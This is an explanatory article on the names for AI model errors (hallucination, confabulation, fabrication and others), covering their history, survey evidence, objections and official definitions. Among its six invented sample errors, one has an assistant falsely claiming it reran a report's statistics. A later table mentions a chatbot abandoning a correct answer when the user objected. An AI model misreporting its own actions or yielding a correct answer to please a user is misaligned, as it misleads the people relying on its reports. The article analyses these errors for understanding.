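# Hallucination, confabulation, fabrication and other names for errors made by AI models

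## The errors to be named and how "hallucination" came to cover them

Hallucination is the usual name for false or unsupported output from an artificial intelligence (AI) model, especially a language model, which is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The name covers errors such as a wrong number in a summary or a reference to an article that does not exist. Many researchers, doctors, philosophers and teachers dislike it and have proposed alternatives, including confabulation, fabrication, bullshit, unfaithful generation, mirage, and simply error. Most of these words suggest why the output went wrong, but they suggest conflicting causes. Judging between them requires some knowledge of how a model produces text.

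### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the model reads a huge collection of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece, which may be a word, part of a word or, in some small early models, a single letter. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the piece that came next in the text. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed this with the word "hello". After the letter "h", a toy network gave "o" a score of 4.1 and "e", the correct next letter, only 2.2. One adjustment might raise the score for "e" to 2.3 and lower the others a little. With enough text and repetition, a model learns spelling, grammar and many facts, since facts help with prediction. But the procedure rewards agreement with the training text,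 whether or not that text is true.

The model writes by computing a probability for each possible next piece of text, picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Engineers call this sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. When Karpathy turned the temperature almost to zero on a small model trained on startup essays, the model repeated one phrase endlessly. Higher settings gave more variety and more mistakes.

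A model with only this training continues text, so it is as likely to follow a question with more questions as with an answer. Chatbot developers therefore train the model further. People rate or compare sample answers, and the developers adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. Raters mostly prefer accurate answers, but they may reward an inaccurate one if they don't notice its errors.

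The content of an answer can come from a document in the prompt (the text the model receives before it starts to write) or from the numbers that training set in the model, where there is no stored article to look up. In practice the two mix. For example, a summary of a medical report takes its figures from the report and relies on training for what such reports usually contain. Many current assistants can also search the web or run programs, and a log records each of these actions.

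### Six sample errors

The following cases are invented and serve as a common test for every term. A user gives an assistant (a chatbot built on a language model) the report of a drug trial in which 24 of 40 patients improved. The user asks for a summary and then asks some further questions.

1. The summary says that 34 patients improved.
2. The summary adds the date on which the drug received its licence. The date is correct, but the report does not contain it.
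3. The assistant cites a study that does not exist. Each new run of the same question brings a different nonexistent study.
4. The assistant repeats a common misconception, however the user words the question.
5. The assistant names the drug's target (the molecule that the drug acts on) wrongly under one wording of the question and correctly under another.
6. The assistant says that it reran the report's statistics. The log shows that it did not.

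Nothing in error 2 is false, but it belongs here because some of the most widely used definitions of hallucination include it, and because a user who asked only for the report's contents could reasonably complain. The six errors also differ in how a user could catch them. Anyone holding the report can find errors 1 and 2. Finding error 3 takes a library search, and error 6 shows only in the log. Asking again exposes error 5 if the wording changes enough, but it doesn't expose error 4, because the answers all agree.

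### Useful inventions and early faults

Popular histories of the word tend to start too late. Some journalists trace it to Karpathy's 2015 post, but *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) puts its earliest documented use in 2000, in work on images. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) In *Why “Hallucination”?*, Pearson (2024) followed up even older sources pointed out by Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, and found separate lines of use in text processing and image processing.

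In research on text processing, "hallucination" meant a fault from the beginning. Tait's *Automatic summarising of English texts*, a Cambridge thesis submitted in December 1982, described a program that condensed short texts by comparing them with stored predictions about familiar topics. As Pearson recounts, Tait criticised an earlier system, FRUMP, for finding in a text the story it was set up to expect, whatever the text contained. Tait called this "the hallucination of matches" and was bothered most that the system gave no sign of trouble. Tait thought it would probably be better for such a program to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text.

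Image researchers used "hallucination" for something they wanted. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, set out to clean up fingerprint images, in which sweat pores leave holes in the ridges and stray marks bridge the gaps between them. The first stage, called "hallucination", was a network that would turn random input into clean, plausible fingerprint patterns. The second was to modify that network to turn a real, noisy print into the nearest clean one. Mjolsness wanted to give the network the right "vocabulary" of outputs before asking it to match any particular input. Developers now build chatbots in a similar way, though the resemblance is a coincidence.

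Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, used the word for enlarging faces in surveillance pictures. Their algorithm compared each part of a small, blurred face with the same part of many training faces, found the closest match and borrowed its fine detail. It then computed a large image that fitted both the borrowed detail and the original pixels. From a few frames of 12 by 16 pixels it could build a face of 96 by 128, with 64 times as many pixels as any one frame. They wrote that the additional pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated". *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (Baker and Kanade, 2002) used "hallucination" as a name for the whole type of algorithm.

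The invented detail was usually good. With around 5,000 training samples, Baker and Kanade's method almost never did worse on faces than a standard way of smoothing between pixels. It did do worse on miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, because it added facial detail to things that were not faces. The method helped or harmed depending on whether the input resembled the training data, a pattern that reappeared when neural networks became the main method of translation. Of the six sample errors, error 2 is the closest to this older sense, since it is a correct detail that came from training and was missing from the input.

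### From unrelated translations to unsupported summaries

Karpathy's post falls between the two attitudes. A small model trained on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia produced imitation articles, including a link to a nonexistent page on a Yahoo site. Karpathy remarked that the model "just hallucinated it". This is a forerunner of error 3, but the tone is amused, and nobody had asked the model for a working link. Karpathy also uses the word, with open admiration, for pages of fake algebraic geometry that looked almost real.

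In machine translation, "hallucination" took on a negative sense. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English systems on one kind of text each, such as law, software manuals or the Koran, and tested them on the other kinds. Given the film subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), the neural system trained on software text produced "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls". An older type of system, built on counts of matching phrases, also failed, but its errors were easier to spot. The version trained on medical text gave "Schaue by dich around", which no reader would take for a translation. Koehn and Knowles worried that hallucinated content would mislead people who use machine translation to get the gist of a foreign text.

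Other translation researchers turned this passing use into a definition. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, reserved the term for translations "completely untethered from the source material". Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, used it for translations that are fluent but unrelated to the source. None of the six sample errors clearly meets this narrow sense, since even the summary with the wrong patient count is plainly about the trial.

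Research on automatic summaries considerably widened the meaning of "hallucination". In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a summary hallucinated if it contained any words that the document did not support. They took 500 BBC articles, each with four machine-written one-sentence summaries and one by a journalist, and had three trained annotators mark the unsupported words in every summary. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained some. They argued that this was partly because most systems are trained to reproduce a reference summary one word at a time, which does not necessarily reward them for keeping to the document.

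Under this definition, errors 1 and 2 both count as hallucinations. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) dealt with errors like error 1, wrong quantities in summaries. Maynez and colleagues give an example like error 2, in which an article about a London mayoral election never mentions the year. One system correctly added "2016", as the BBC's own journalist had done. They called this a factual hallucination and were willing to accept such additions when they improved a summary.

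Studies differed on how often the additions were true. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the material that systems brought in from outside the document was wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, reported that much of the hallucinated content they examined was true. The difference may partly be due to the systems studied. Maynez and colleagues had already noticed that models with broad prior training on text made the largest share of correct additions, as one would expect if they had more facts to add.

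The older, approving sense had not quite disappeared from text research. Pearson thinks the image researchers' usage never spread to text research, but Maynez and colleagues also wrote that open-ended writing, such as a story, "requires the model to hallucinate text". In that passage, hallucinating is what a model does when it has no source to follow, and it becomes a fault only when the task supplies one.

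### Chatbots and dictionaries

All these definitions need a source text to compare the output with. A chatbot answering a question from memory has none, so the meaning of "hallucination" had to widen again. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition as output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", but notes that researchers working on question answering mainly treated knowledge of the world as the source. Any false answer is then unfaithful to its source. The technology company Meta had already dropped the source altogether when it released its BlenderBot 2 chatbot in July 2021. It warned of hallucinations and explained them as "confident statements that are not true".

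The word "hallucination" spread beyond computer science after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) searched fourteen databases and found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination from other fields before that date. Afterwards medicine, law and other fields wrote their own definitions, which did not agree. Newspapers used the word for chatbots' mistakes in general. In 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary added an AI sense, and "hallucinate" became a word of the year. Maleki and colleagues note that Dictionary.com counted 46% more searches for it than the year before.

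In popular use, "hallucination" now means a confident falsehood, which covers errors 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. It excludes error 2, because there what the model says is true. Yet error 2 comes closest to what Baker and Kanade meant, and the summarization researchers still counted it. So a technical paper and a newspaper can both report how often a model hallucinates but count different errors.

The newer sense has since returned to image research. Baker and Kanade had used "hallucination" for a method of enlarging small pictures. Twenty-five years later, *Hallucination Score* (2025), by researchers at the University of Waterloo and Samsung, uses it for the worst fault of such methods. Older methods average over the many possible originals and produce a blur. Newer ones choose a single possibility, so the result is sharp but may give a person somebody else's face or change the wording of a sign. The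 paper counts only such mistakes as hallucinations, so a blurred picture can be poor and still contain none. To measure them, the researchers had the OpenAI model GPT-4o score enlarged pictures, and on 276 of these its scores differed from the average human rating about as much as those of the 11 individual raters did.

### What a name can answer

Given this history, users who see the word "hallucination" learn that something may be wrong with an output, but little about what to do next. A more specific name could help them answer one or more of four questions.

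The errors differ in what the output conflicts with. Error 1 conflicts with the trial report, error 4 with facts about the world, and error 6 with the log of the assistant's actions. Error 2 conflicts with nothing, except perhaps an instruction to keep to the report.

False statements can have different causes. Errors 3 and 4 are both false statements, but one changes on every run and the other never does. A name based on chance in sampling fits only the one that changes, and a fix for one error may not fix the other.

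The errors differ in whether the model had the right answer available. In error 1, the correct figure was in the prompt. In error 5, the model gives the correct target when the wording is changed, so the information was available in some form. In error 3, there may have been no suitable study to find, and the best answer would have been that the assistant knew of none.

The names differ in whether they imply intent. A colleague who claimed to have rerun the statistics, knowing that they had not, would be lying, and calling error 6 a "lie" or "fabrication" carries some of the same accusation. "Hallucination" tends to suggest an honest mistake, since a person who hallucinates sincerely reports what seems to be there.

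## The case for keeping "hallucination" and the objections to it

Ji and colleagues defend the word by comparing faulty text with a human hallucination. They use a medical definition of a hallucination as something a waking person sees, hears or feels without an appropriate outside stimulus, and shorten it to "an unreal perception that feels real". They argue that hallucinated text is similar because it seems to be based on a real source, although it is hard to say which part. It is also hard to spot at first glance, just as a person has trouble telling a hallucination from an ordinary perception.

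The word "hallucination" captures how convincing these errors can be. A nonexistent study with plausible authors, a journal and a year doesn't put a reader on guard the way a garbled sentence does. *Artificial Intelligence Hallucinations in Dentistry* (2026) distinguishes hallucinations from ordinary software bugs because hallucinations "simulate being correct".

Some evidence suggests that users mind deceptive presentation more than the falsehood itself. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, had 193 people without professional AI experience question chatbots in sessions designed to provoke hallucinations and rate the answers on a scale from −1 to +1. The average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for how well they could verify the sources, and 0.09 for whether the presentation was free of deception. These ratings are impressions, and the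 researchers did not check which answers were true.

In medicine, the person who hallucinates may take what they perceive for real, whereas in Ji and colleagues' analogy, the reader of the text makes that mistake. Their account doesn't require the model to perceive or believe anything. It justifies the term by how an error looks to a reader and leaves open how the error came about.

The other argument for keeping the word is that doctors, journalists, companies and the general public already use it. Anyone who switched to a new term would have to explain it each time, and people who searched for the new term would miss years of research published under the old one.

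### Two audits of how researchers use the word

The practical argument would be stronger if everyone meant the same thing by "hallucination". Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases, most of them medical or scientific, for definitions in material from January 2013 to October 2023. They found 3,753 records, of which 333 defined AI hallucination, either in their own words or by relying on another paper. Just over half of the 333 concerned academic work (88) or health (82), and only four concerned machine translation.

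The definitions disagreed even within translation, where one paper counted output as a hallucination only if it was unrelated to the source, while another counted any inadequate translation. The standard of comparison also varied among source documents, facts about the world and the model's training data.

Maleki and colleagues also made a table of rival terms, including confabulation, delusion, factual errors, fabrication, falsification and hasty generalization. The rivals had the same problem. One paper used "confabulation" for plausible but incorrect answers, and another used it without a definition. Maleki and colleagues noted that "confabulation" and "delusion", like "hallucination", have links to mental illness. They preferred "fact fabrication" for the errors and, for their cause, "stochastic parroting", meaning the repetition of patterns in the training data without understanding.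 Their review can't show how common any of the rivals is, because every search included the word "hallucination" and would have missed a paper that wrote only of confabulation.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues concentrated on NLP. They found 164 papers published up to April 19, 2024, mainly in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research in the field. They removed those that barely discussed the subject and read the remaining 103, of which only 44 defined hallucination. The definitions combined attributes such as fluency, confidence, conflict with the source and conflict with the facts. The researchers counted 31 combinations, which they call frameworks.

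Yet 87 of the 103 papers measured hallucination, so at least 43 measured it without defining it. The methods also varied, with 25 different statistical scores and 18 purpose-built datasets or models.

The same researchers surveyed people who study or use language models. They recruited by email, direct message and social media, partly through 15 randomly chosen American universities, and kept 171 complete responses out of 223. About three quarters of the respondents were academics. More than 92% considered hallucination a weakness of the models, though about 12% also connected it with creativity. The respondents' definitions of the word fell into 12 frameworks.

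Respondents could name an alternative term in one question, which gave "fabrications" and "confabulations" as examples. The paper reports that 54.32% preferred "hallucination" or had no other term in mind. This figure overstates support for the word because it includes people who simply had no alternative to suggest.

The result for "fabrication" is harder to interpret. The paper says that "among the remaining responses", 40.46% of participants mentioned it. If this means 40.46% of those who offered an alternative, about 18% of all respondents chose "fabrication". If it means 40.46% of everyone, only about 5% are left for all the other suggestions, which included confabulation, misinformation, overconfidence and randomness. The arithmetic doesn't settle which reading is right. The 54.32% corresponds to 88 people out of 162, and to no whole number out of 171, but 40.46% corresponds to no whole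 number out of either 162 or the remaining 74. It would be a mistake to quote the figure as the share of researchers who prefer "fabrication". The examples in the question may also have prompted some participants to suggest the word.

### The objection that models do not perceive

Søren Østergaard, a professor of clinical medicine, and Kristoffer Nielbo, director of the Center for Humanities Computing at Aarhus University, rejected the comparison with perception altogether in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in 2023. As Maleki and colleagues summarize it, they argued that AI models have no senses and that the models' errors come from data and prompts, not from the absence of a stimulus.

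Østergaard and Nielbo prefer more specific labels. The Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin* gives two of their suggestions, "non sequitur" for a conclusion that does not follow and "hasty generalization" for a strong claim based on too little data. They argue that specific labels would help people understand how errors arise and so make models more reliable. They asked GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, for advice on alternatives.

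One reply is that a metaphor need not fit in every respect. Computer viruses are not alive, but the name is still useful. The System Hallucination Scale uses the clinical word this way and explicitly denies that it implies any equivalence between human and machine experience.

But even if we don't require a hallucination to involve the senses, the medical definition is a poor fit for some of the errors that people call hallucinations, because it requires the stimulus to be absent. In error 1, the prompt contains the trial report with the correct figure of 24 patients, so writing 34 is more like misreading a road sign than seeing a sign on an empty road. Error 3 fits the definition much better because the study does not exist.

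The proposed replacements "non sequitur" and "hasty generalization" don't cover every error either. Neither describes turning 24 into 34, for example. Both terms also name faults of reasoning, so they compare models to human thought instead of human perception. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject mental comparisons more broadly, including "confabulation" and "bullshit."

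### The stigma objection

Østergaard and Nielbo also argue that the metaphor links the failures of a technology with a symptom of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia, and could undermine efforts to reduce the stigma attached to it.

In a similar exchange in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2023, the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton criticized the internist Teva Brender for using "hallucination" in an article about AI in medical practice, and recommended "confabulation" instead. Brender agreed that "hallucination" was stigmatizing and that writers should abandon it, but had doubts about the replacement. Confabulation means producing a false memory without intending to deceive, and Brender thought the word still suggested something with goals, which raised the question of sentience. The radiology news site AuntMinnie.com covered the exchange in *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate*.

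Thornton soon moved to another term. Three weeks later, in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) thanked Brender and proposed "AI misinformation". They thought this term was more accurate, easier for the public to understand and free of stigma, and that it didn't attribute lifelike qualities to AI. They, too, asked a chatbot for a suitable word and quoted its answer, "misinformation".

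These doctors assert the harm without measuring it. No published study seems to have tested whether reading about AI "hallucinations" changes how people think of those who have real hallucinations. Researchers could test this fairly simply by randomly assigning people to read one of two versions of an article about chatbot mistakes, one using "hallucination" and the other "error", and then asking both groups for their views of people with schizophrenia.

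The closest evidence is about other words. *Stigma by any other name* describes an experiment on whether the word "stigma" is itself stigmatizing. In it, 340 people in the United States read a short description of a person with schizophrenia. One sentence used "stigma", "prejudice" or "reactions" to describe the possible attitudes of the person's coworkers. The choice of word did not affect the readers' own stigma ratings, although they found "reactions" the least disrespectful. However, attitudes toward people with schizophrenia seem to have improved after Japan renamed the condition.

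Neither case is very close to the AI one. A diagnosis is a label for a patient, and people may react to it more strongly than to a symptom's name borrowed for a machine. Hallucinations also occur outside mental illness, since drugs, sensory deprivation and migraine can cause them. But the lack of evidence does not show that the metaphor is harmless. A psychiatrist who writes for patients can easily avoid the word, and doing so may spare someone an unpleasant association. Avoiding it is harder for a researcher who needs to connect new work with the existing literature, and who must weigh that difficulty against an unmeasured benefit.

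### Quirks and blame

Critics from computing and public policy worry more that the word helps the companies that make the models. The computer scientist Mary Shaw called the fashion for it "appalling", objecting that the word makes software seem human and presents plain errors as "idiosyncratic quirks of the system".

The survey by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues is partial evidence against Shaw's concern that the word makes errors sound like harmless quirks, since more than 92% of respondents called hallucination a weakness. However, most of them worked in or near AI, and the concern applies at least as much to the public, who may have only the name to judge by.

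Förster and Skop go further and accuse technology companies of using the metaphor to make their models seem human and to deflect responsibility for false output. *Concern around saying AI hallucinates*, from the United Nations University, argues that the effect of the word is to shift blame from developers to a machine that cannot be responsible, and to draw attention away from real causes such as incomplete training data and the lack of reliable fact-checking.

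Researchers were using the word for serious faults long before ChatGPT, which counts against a purely commercial explanation. Companies could still have found it convenient later, but it is hard to infer their motives from their use of the same word as everyone else.

OpenAI has also discussed causes while keeping the word. According to BrainAI Pro's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI post, the company argues that standard tests encourage hallucinations. Most tests score only the share of correct answers, so a model that guesses will do better than one that answers "I don't know". OpenAI proposes to penalize confident errors and give credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty. A critic could reply that this spreads the responsibility among everyone who designs tests. But the explanation is still about human decisions that developers can change, so the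 word does not prevent people from discussing them.

People can also shift blame without using the word "hallucination". Air Canada's support chatbot wrongly told a customer that it was possible to apply for a bereavement discount after buying the ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay damages. The airline's defence depended on treating software as an independent agent, which is the way of thinking that Förster and Skop fear. The ruling suggests that a company's liability need not depend on how people describe its software.

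### Laboratory definitions and the six errors

The leading laboratories still use "hallucination", but in more than one sense. According to BrainAI Pro's summary, OpenAI's post uses the word for false information that a model gives confidently, which is close to popular use. Google developers called hallucinations "errors with confidence" in a 2023 television interview that Hatem and colleagues cite.

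A short definition like this doesn't settle how to count hallucinations. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40* reports two figures from OpenAI's own tests of its GPT-5.2 Thinking model. The rate of incorrect claims was 0.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking and 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error was 5.8%, compared with 7.3% and 8.8% for the same two models. The improvement therefore ranges from about 21% to about 47%, depending on the measure and the earlier model.

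Readers do not always get enough information to make such comparisons. OpenAI reported its tests of a later model in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test. The card omits even the number of test items.

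Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview includes separate tests for factual hallucinations, input hallucinations and the handling of questions with false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent summary of the report, describes the two kinds of hallucination as distinct failure modes. Judging by their names, factual hallucinations seem to be errors about the world, and input hallucinations errors about the material the model receives.

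The main definitions cover different sets of the six sample errors:

| Meaning of "hallucination" | Sample errors covered |
|---|---|
| A translation unrelated to its source | None |
| Content that the supplied source contradicts or cannot confirm, as in Ji and colleagues | 1 and 2, and also 6 if the log counts as part of the source |
| A confident false statement, as in popular use and OpenAI's post | 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 |
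| A response that the training data does not justify | 3 and probably 5; error 1 is a problem case |
| Fluent output that is false, weakly grounded, incoherent or misleading, as in the System Hallucination Scale | All six |

Østergaard and Nielbo describe the standard based on training data as the usual one in AI, but it has odd results. It excludes error 4 if the misconception is common in the training text, because the text then supports the false answer. It also handles error 1 badly, because the training data contains nothing about this trial and so justifies neither the false figure of 34 nor the true figure of 24. Adding the input as a second possible justification solves the problem with error 1 but not the one with error 4.

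### Whether a strict definition would be enough

Many researchers who dislike the present confusion would keep "hallucination" and define it properly. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues ask authors to state which framework they use, and ask the field to agree on separate definitions of "hallucination", "confabulation", "fabrication" and "misinformation". Maleki and colleagues consider two ways forward promising, a formal definition and the consistent use of more specific terms.

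This works within a single study. The System Hallucination Scale paper uses "hallucination" for a property of the output, "reliability" for what objective tests measure, and "perceived reliability" for what its own questionnaire measures. A reader who disagrees with these choices can still tell what the scores mean.

Agreement across studies has been slower. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (2026) still found definitions that were inconsistent or even contradictory. The scope of any shared definition would also be difficult to choose. A definition limited to output that conflicts with a supplied source would exclude the nonexistent study in error 3, probably the kind of error most people think of first. A broader definition would cover that study, but also a correct licence date.

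The more common solution in recent work is to keep "hallucination" as a general term and add a qualifier. Anthropic does this with "factual" and "input". *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review from November 2026, distinguishes factual, context-conflicting, input-conflicting and citation hallucinations. Most of the information in these phrases is in the qualifier, so "citation error" would direct a reader to the reference list just as well as "citation hallucination". But it would also cover a misspelled author's name or a wrong page number, and it would lose the warning, from Ji and colleagues' comparison, that the reference may look entirely real.

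## Confabulation as a comparison with human memory

The term "confabulation" compares a model's errors to faults of memory rather than perception. In medicine, people confabulate when they sincerely report a false memory. A patient who has spent a month in hospital may answer a question about yesterday by describing an ordinary day at the office. The story is usually coherent and often draws on real experiences, and the patient tends to stay confident in it even when shown evidence against it.

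The usual causes of confabulation are injuries and diseases that affect memory, such as a burst aneurysm near the front of the brain, dementia, and Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that mostly affects heavy drinkers. Doctors distinguish provoked confabulation, which is a response to a question, from spontaneous confabulation, which has no such trigger. The provoked form is common in people with memory loss. The spontaneous form is rarer, and some patients who have it act on their false memories, for example by trying to leave the hospital for work.

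A narrow definition of confabulation covers only false memories. Some philosophers prefer a broad one, which covers any account a person gives without realizing it is poorly grounded. Healthy people confabulate in this sense too. In one classic experiment, shoppers chose among identical pairs of stockings and said they had chosen by quality, though position on the table seems to have influenced them. A model's false statement about a drug's target fits the broad definition if a model can give an account at all, but it fits the narrow one only if a general fact counts as a memory.

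### Why people apply the word to models

The journalist Benj Edwards proposed "confabulation" for chatbots in Ars Technica in April 2023, arguing that it captured how a model fills a gap in its information with something plausible. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, later made the medical case for the term. Like Østergaard and Nielbo, they object to comparing a model's errors to faults in perception. Confabulation is a fault in what a person produces, so it is closer to a model's false answer, and the word doesn't imply lying. They concede that the term is less familiar and less evocative than "hallucination".

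Smith and colleagues think randomness in a model's output probably explains its confabulations. Randomness can't be the whole explanation, because error 4, the common misconception, appears in every run.

They also draw an analogy with brain anatomy. Confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere, and they say this leaves the left hemisphere dominant, which they describe as literal, fond of order and too optimistic about itself. They compare current models to this unchecked left hemisphere, and a human reviewer to the missing right one. But neurologists tend to trace confabulation to smaller areas in and near the frontal lobes, not to the loss of a whole hemisphere. Having a person check medical output is good advice regardless of the analogy.

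Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern neural networks, prefers the word "confabulation" for a different reason. In a 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review, he argued that people confabulate all the time and that half-remembered details are a normal part of conversation. For example, eyewitnesses may "remember" broken glass after someone asks how fast two cars were going when they "smashed" into each other. If Hinton is right, using the word compares models with healthy people and need not suggest a disease. But the comparison then explains less about why a particular answer is false, because people reconstruct accurate memories in the same way.

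Neural network researchers had used "confabulation" much earlier and in a more favourable sense. In the 1990s Stephen Thaler used it for the new patterns that a network produces when damage or random noise disturbs its connections. A second network then searched these patterns for useful ideas. Robert Hecht-Nielsen (2005) used the word for selecting the most likely concept in a given context, which resembles predicting the next word.

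### NIST's definition and later official texts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary guidance on AI risks, officially uses the term "confabulation". The generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists confabulation as one of 12 risks and defines it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. The profile also applies the term to output that departs from the prompt or other input, and to output that contradicts the model's earlier statements.

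NIST's definition covers errors 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and arguably error 2, since the licence date doesn't match the report. It doesn't mention memory or gaps. In effect, NIST takes the popular meaning of "hallucination", widens it a little and gives it another name. A footnote indicates that NIST did this because some commenters had complained that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines, which NIST treats as a risk in itself. The footnote doesn't address whether "confabulation" does the same.

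A few months before the profile came out, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* added an entry for "Confabulation (also known as Hallucination)". Jesse Dunietz, Reva Schwartz and Elham Tabassi of NIST worked on both documents, so the two are not independent. The joint definition lists repetition of training data as one cause, so it includes misconceptions a model learned from its training text.

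Later official texts have not consistently followed NIST in using "confabulation". In February 2026 the US Treasury published an AI lexicon for the financial sector, which it announced in *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* together with a risk framework adapted from NIST's. ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury releases first of AI resources* (2026) says the lexicon draws on industry standards and government sources. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the lexicon's terms include "hallucination", though its use is optional and it does not represent official Treasury views. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *AI Glossary* credits NIST for its definition of generative AI but lists "Hallucination" as a term.

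The US defense department's Chief Digital and AI Office has an entry for "hallucination" but none for "confabulation". The omission is weak evidence against NIST's choice of "confabulation", because several entries describe the field as of December 2023, before NIST's profile appeared. The "hallucination" entry refers to "the model's perception of patterns in the data", the kind of wording that Smith and colleagues object to.

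NIST is now revising its main framework, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which carries a notice that the White House has asked for references to misinformation to be removed. NIST therefore seems unlikely to choose as a replacement "AI misinformation", the term Thornton's group moved to after recommending "confabulation".

### Whether confabulated text has value

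Most people who propose the word "confabulation" want models to confabulate less. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, argue that the tendency also has value. People who lack information often make sense of a situation by telling a coherent story about it. Sui and colleagues define confabulation in models as a similar "narrative impulse", and they predicted that hallucinated text would be more story-like than accurate text.

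To measure this, they trained a program on Reddit texts that experts had labelled as stories or non-stories. The program estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that a new text was a story, and they used this as a score for "narrativity". They then scored three collections of dialogue responses that already had labels for hallucination. The averages were:

| Collection | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Accurate |
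|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | no such label | 0.638 |

In a regression on 43,842 responses, the odds of a hallucination label were about 1.9 times as high at the highest possible narrativity score as at the lowest.

The averages agree with the prediction, but they are weak evidence that current chatbots tell stories to fill gaps. People wrote the original FaithDial responses, and BEGIN mixes human responses with those of older models such as GPT-2. Only HaluEval uses hallucinated responses from ChatGPT, which its creators instructed to write plausible false answers. The difference in HaluEval is 0.017, about a ninth of the typical spread among scores. The clearest result is therefore about people who stray from their source, and it fits the claim that humans tell stories to fill gaps.

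Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like responses scored higher on an automatic measure of coherence. The relationship was statistically significant but tiny, with a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of how much a regression explains) of 0.004. They do not claim that narrativity causes coherence, and they had not yet tested whether readers benefit from it. Even if readers do, an accurate answer can also be a good story. Invented details may be welcome in a novel, but they don't help a doctor who asks for a drug's target.

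### Comparisons with symptoms and cognitive biases

*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with patients in more detail. It reserves "hallucination" for speech recognition programs such as OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes insert words that nobody said, especially when a recording is silent or unclear. As in a human hallucination, the program responds to a weak or missing signal as if it contained speech. The paper prefers "confabulation" for false statements by language models.

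They describe three conditions in which ChatGPT is likely to confabulate: it lacks the information, the prompt is vague, or the question needs several steps of reasoning or contains a trick. For example, both people and models may answer "two" when someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

De Boer and colleagues limit the comparison to behaviour. People and models both fill gaps and produce coherent accounts, but models have no memories of personal experience, no conscious model of themselves and none of the brain's executive control. In their view, a model that repeats a mistake from its training data is "simply misinformed" and has not confabulated. Their use of the term therefore excludes error 4, which the European and American definition includes.

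The comparison also extends to treatment. Patients can learn to ask whether an experience makes sense and whether other people share it. Similarly, developers can make a model re-examine its answer, look up sources or submit the answer to another model. The methods are similar, but engineers had already developed theirs, so it's unclear what psychiatry would add.

Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, accept "confabulation" as a better general word but want more specific names from psychology, mostly faults of memory and biases in judgment:

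| Name | Meaning in people | Example or suggested parallel in models |
|---|---|---|
| Source amnesia | Remembering something but not where it came from | Llama 2 described detritivores and then cited a nonexistent article as its source |
| Recency effect | Giving recent information too much weight | Training on human feedback may favour recent answers that pleased users |
| Availability heuristic | Relying on what comes to mind easily | GPT-3 called a nurse "she" without any information about the nurse's gender |
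| Suggestibility | Adding false details to a memory after a hint | Google's Bard gave up a correct calculus answer when the user objected |
| Cognitive dissonance | Discomfort from conflicting beliefs | Llama 2 called pit bulls both easy and difficult to train |
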